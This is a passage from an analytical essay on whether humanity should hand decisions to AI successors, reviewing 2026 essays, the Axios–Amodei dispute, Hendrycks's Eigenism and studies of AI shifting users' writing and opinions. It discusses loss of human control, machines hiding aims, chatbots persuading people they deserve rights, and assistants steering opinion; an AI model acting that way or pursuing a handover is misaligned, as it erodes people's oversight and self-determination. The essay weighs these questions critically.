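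To reverse a decision, people need the ability as well as the right. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals later. It points out that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, a law that lets people take back the power grid from machines is little use if no one remembers how to run it. People who want to keep the choice open would have to practise doing such work themselves. A hospital might work without its scheduling software for one week a year.

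### Waiting

Keeping options open is a reason to delay any handover to machines. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* ends with a short case for delay. Individual people could become much smarter and wiser than they are, humanity as a whole could improve even more, and a wiser humanity might then decide on some kind of handover. Kulveit thinks that would be very different from drifting into a handover through competition.

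Even someone who cares only about total welfare has a reason to wait. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The universe will last so long that starting late would be a small loss compared with a mistake that could forfeit the whole future.

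But a delay works only if everyone who could build successors keeps to it. Governments have sometimes agreed to restrict weapons that any one of them could have built, so the three AI entrepreneurs Kulveit quotes overstate the case when they think the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or leave it to others. Such agreements are difficult to reach and enforce, though. People may also die during a delay from diseases that machines could have cured. And people may not use the time to reflect. If they must wait until everybody agrees, they may wait forever, and then they will have chosen the human future without admitting it. Setting a date to reconsider would help, as would saying in advance what evidence would change the decision.

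### Handing decisions to reflective machines

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually let machines make most high-stakes decisions. The pseudonymous blogger wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay argues that machines could be more virtuous than people, because designers can aim for virtue, which evolution didn't do. It adds that machines could be far more intelligent, and quick enough to keep up with a world that machines are changing.

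Under the proposal, people should have strong evidence before a handover that the machines aren't hiding other aims, are good at philosophy, and have stable preferences but will revise them for good reasons. The machines should also have done well at smaller jobs, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral views would produce less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody guides would produce less than a tenth of the compromise's value, or under 1% of the best. But these guesses depend on a scale for comparing such futures, which the three panels did not have.

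If there are moral truths, the machines should follow them. If there aren't, they should act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, half the seats go to people who want the greatest total welfare, 30% to those with a person-affecting view, and 20% to those who think a new life adds value only above a certain level of well-being. Such a parliament would need rules to stop a group with 51% of the seats from taking everything, and choosing those rules raises the problems of bargaining again.

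The choice of whether to accept machine successors depends heavily on whether greater intelligence brings better values. It may, since a more intelligent being can see more of the consequences of its actions and notice when its principles conflict, and people have sometimes given up cruel practices after hearing arguments against them. But Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence can also make a being with bad goals more dangerous. Even expertise in ethics may not improve conduct much. In 2014 Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust reported that, on most of their measures, ethics professors behaved no better than other professors.

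Bentham's Bulldog would hand over only to machines that are intelligent and already care about doing right. The essay suggests testing for this by asking professional philosophers whether the machines are better than the best humans at philosophy. One of Forethought's readers had an AI write a critique of the essay, with the good point that philosophers who disagree about which populations are best can't tell whether a machine has found the answer. They could check whether it reasons consistently and gets its facts right, but several incompatible views might pass that check.

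Another reader saw a problem with requiring machines to be aligned with human values. If those values differ greatly from the true morality, a machine that shares them has no reason to accept the true morality, and one that does accept it would count as misaligned. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that humans value finding out what is right. But people who value this also value other things, and may not want it to override them.

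The essay rejects a human veto by comparing it to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would certainly lose games. But the beginner and Carlsen both want checkmate, whereas people and machines might disagree about what counts as winning. A better comparison might be an architect designing a house for the widow. The architect knows far more about houses, but the widow has to live in this one and can reasonably refuse a staircase she doesn't want.

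Readers also worried about whoever controls the machines. A company or state could build virtuous machines, wait until people had handed them power, and then rewrite them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project, or requiring models from several companies to agree before they act. Either would make the machines harder to capture. But one reader noted that only a few actors would need to conspire, and that whoever captured the machines would capture every institution at once.

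On reversibility, the essay points out that human rule can also be permanent, since people have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. Leaving humans in charge therefore does not automatically keep the future open. The essay also proposes a legal process, like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take power back. But if the machines were much stronger than humans, the process would work only if they chose to honour it.

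The essay's most promising idea may be a deal in which humans keep the solar system and machines use the rest of the universe for whatever is morally best. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so each side would give up something it values less than the other side does. Many people would still object if the machines filled those galaxies with lives barely worth living, as the essay admits. Humans would also have to trust the machines to respect the border for millions of years.

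### Keeping decisions with people

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent machine to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

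People could consent to being governed by a machine, as passengers let a pilot fly the plane and voters let representatives write laws. If a nation voted for this, blocking its choice in the name of self-determination would seem odd. But Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that a person be free not to be free. By the same reasoning, people might hand over power for a limited time but not permanently, and a vote today could not bind grandchildren who had no part in it.

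It is harder to say what self-determination requires once machines have interests. Bentham's Bulldog expects almost all future minds to be digital, and argues that denying them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. If each of them had a vote, humans would soon be a small minority, and anyone who could copy the machines could create more voters. So people who want to keep governing themselves and to treat machines fairly would need to decide how many such machines to build before building them.

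This argument became a public quarrel in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

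Amodei replied the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios's report had blurred the difference between governing society and completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control to position themselves commercially and politically without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

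The distinction is sound, but some decisions are hard to place on either side. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources based on what the systems thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps using rules derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. People could also lose control one task at a time. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

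The executives seem to disagree less about what should happen than their statements suggest. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. He said in a lecture that people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball adapted the lecture in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), where he said the views were his own. All these people work for companies that profit from more capable machines, so their agreement that humans should stay in charge is reassuring only if it changes what the companies sell.

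### Bringing machines in gradually

The shared future has its own proposal. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, suggests that people and machines should value everyone's well-being in proportion to how closely they are connected. For an agent or community with identity pattern u, the value of an outcome is

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the well-being of individual i, and c(i) is the share of the pattern that i carries. The pattern includes memories, relationships, projects and customs. Individuals who carry the same piece split the credit for it. If a hundred villagers know a song, each gets a hundredth of the credit, but if only the widow knows it, she gets all the credit.

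Hendrycks uses this to explain why the mayor of Chicago shouldn't sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels intense bliss. The mayor works for a particular community, and the machine has no connection to it. The equation also gives a reason not to make everybody alike, since another copy of the same contented person adds almost no value.

Machines would become connected by taking on roles, building up local histories and forming lasting relationships. They should have little autonomy until then, and they should arrive only as fast as society can assimilate them. Machines with private memories of particular people would also have a reason to protect those people, since a machine that lost them would lose part of itself. This approach treats machines as immigrants, whereas the usual fear about succession is that they will absorb or displace us.

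The equation protects humanity against being outnumbered, but not against machines with much higher well-being. Suppose a community's pattern has ten equally large pieces, and its human members carry all ten and each have a well-being of 1. The total is 1. Suppose a trillion machines then replace them, sharing only one piece, the language. However many machines there are, they divide that single piece, so if their well-being is also 1, the total is 0.1. But if each has a well-being of 100, the total is 10, which is higher than the total for the humans. Hendrycks might say that such machines would share much less than a tenth of the pattern, but even higher well-being could make up for that.

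Connectedness also seems a poor guide to how much someone matters. A newborn carries very little of the community's pattern, and a villager who knows only what her neighbours know carries less than the last singer of an old song. Few people would think the singer's toothache matters more than theirs. People could also keep saying that machines weren't assimilated yet, just as many colonists never accepted Indians who had taken up English ways. If the machines can suffer, they need some protection before anyone feels connected to them.

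Still, the rule about pace doesn't depend on the equation. If people admit a few machines to a few roles and watch what happens, they can stop more easily than if they admit a billion at once.

### Who may decide for everyone

In *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, Brian J. A. Boyd asks who the "we" is in proposals like these about what "we" should do. AI companies tend to speak for all humanity. Their critics call the companies an elite and claim to speak for the oppressed. Boyd thinks the critics often point to real injustice but can't build a stable order, because anyone who gains enough authority to act is open to the same complaint. He prefers to start with communities that share an idea of a good life. "Amistics", a word from a novel by Neal Stephenson, means choosing technologies as the Amish do, by asking whether each one fits the way of life they want.

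Boyd describes a careful attempt to speak for everyone, in which researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute had a chatbot ask about 500 people how it should answer moral questions. The chatbot summarised the values behind their answers, and people voted on which value was wiser in a given situation. 89% thought their preferred value had been stated and placed fairly, even if it hadn't won. But Boyd repeats MacIntyre's warning that power lies with those who decide which alternatives people can choose between. When a parent asked the chatbot about a child who hated his Ritalin, it suggested talking to the doctor. Boyd doubts that a company's chatbot would ever suggest taking the boy out of school.

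The villagers were in the same position, since they were offered only one kind of school. People who can choose only between succession now and succession later have also lost most of their choice before they vote.

Boyd suggests building several wise AIs, each trained in one tradition, and having them discuss contentious questions under human guidance. This might help the dialogue that the third panel valued, though someone would have to choose which traditions to include and who would speak for each. A more basic limit on local choice is that communities can make their own decisions about AI only if nobody decides for all of them whether machines take over the planet. An Amish community can refuse a tractor whatever its neighbours do, but it couldn't opt out of a machine takeover.

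Opinion surveys provide little authority for that decision. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 25 countries from spring 2025, in which 50% of Americans but 28% of Japanese were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Castro mentions a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that such centres would raise electricity costs. People can have these worries without having a view on whether machines should succeed humans. The gap between the United States and Japan also shows that the result of a vote could depend on whether votes were counted by country or worldwide.

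No voting rule can establish its own authority, but it seems reasonable to demand much broader consent for a choice that permanently rules out the others. If people decline to build successors, those who wanted them are disappointed but can keep arguing for them. If people go ahead with replacement, those who objected lose their descendants and any chance to change the decision. A bare majority might be enough to fund a trial of machine judges in traffic courts, but even large majorities in most countries, in two votes thirty years apart, might not be enough for a permanent handover.

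### Whether the choosers are already changing

A second vote would be worth less if machines had changed the voters in the meantime. Sakai and colleagues asked 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to write three emails to a boss, each in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For the other two, an AI supplied a direct draft and an indirect one, which they could edit. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and other signs of an indirect style per 100 words.

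Working alone, the Japanese participants used more of these than the Americans did. They used 3.7 fewer than before when given the direct draft, but the indirect draft changed their count by only 0.2. The Americans used 4.9 more with the indirect draft, and their count changed by only 0.5 with the direct one. In every group, on average, more than 85% of the words in the final email came from the draft.

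People mostly sent what the machine wrote. The researchers had picked drafts with strongly contrasting styles, and they left out participants who hadn't asked for both. They didn't check whether anyone wrote differently afterwards without help. A Japanese worker who sends a blunt email hasn't necessarily come to value bluntness, though colleagues who receive many such emails may come to expect it.

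The direction of the change depends on the machine. In a writing experiment with Indian participants, *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that even a model built in India often suggested Western customs. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, the model suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that its user was Indian didn't help. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that a shared assistant could make each person easier to understand while reducing the variety of language in the population. Assistants that adapt to each user could preserve that variety.

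Opinions matter more than style for a decision about succession. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when a language model rewrote people's posts about feminism, it tended to make them more favourable. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found in a simulation that an AI instructed to be neutral pulled a group's opinions away from the extremes. But the first result concerns the opinions expressed in the posts, which their writers may not have held, and the second came from simulated discussions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, describes more direct evidence. After people wrote with a biased model, their own survey answers moved towards its bias.

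All this shows how AI could change what people think about being replaced, but not that it has. Researchers could test for such a change by asking people about machine successors, randomly assigning them to assistants from different companies for a year, and then asking again. If the answers moved towards whatever each assistant tended to say, a later majority for succession would resemble pupils praising a school that had taught them to praise it. So would a majority against succession if the assistants had been trained to defend human control. Blackford may be right that people have to choose by their present values, but they could still want to know where those values came from.

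### An idea that comforts

Ideas about succession can also spread without any machine promoting them. Kulveit thinks the pressure to find a comforting view is strongest among people close to AI development, who need a story in which they are heroes, they are on the right side of history, and the future will be good. The claim that machines are our children, or the next stage of evolution, meets all three needs. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that knowing about this pressure may help people resist it.

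Kulveit thinks chatbots that claim to be conscious and form bonds with people can gain resources and followers, while companies have reasons to make their chatbots deny being conscious. He also warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. For example, a chatbot might convince thousands of people that it deserves rights only because it has become more persuasive.

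His explanation fits what Teslo heard in San Francisco, but it is a hypothesis about why an idea spreads, and he offers no measurements. It also doesn't address whether the idea is true. A comforting idea may be true, just as a patient who is relieved to hear that a lump is harmless may well have a harmless lump. One commenter complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' views by their psychology before answering their arguments, and thought someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. People who warn of catastrophe can also see themselves as heroes.

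Kulveit thinks successionism is false for two reasons unrelated to comfort. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects that replacement would require force or trickery. He also thinks we understand consciousness and value too poorly to risk destroying them. Shiller, who would allow only voluntary replacement, could accept the first point and still hope to persuade people. The second is harder for him to answer because he has doubts about whether we could recognise an artificial mind.

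An engineer who finds machine succession consoling can still test the belief by asking whether he would find the argument as convincing if it required him to give up his job.
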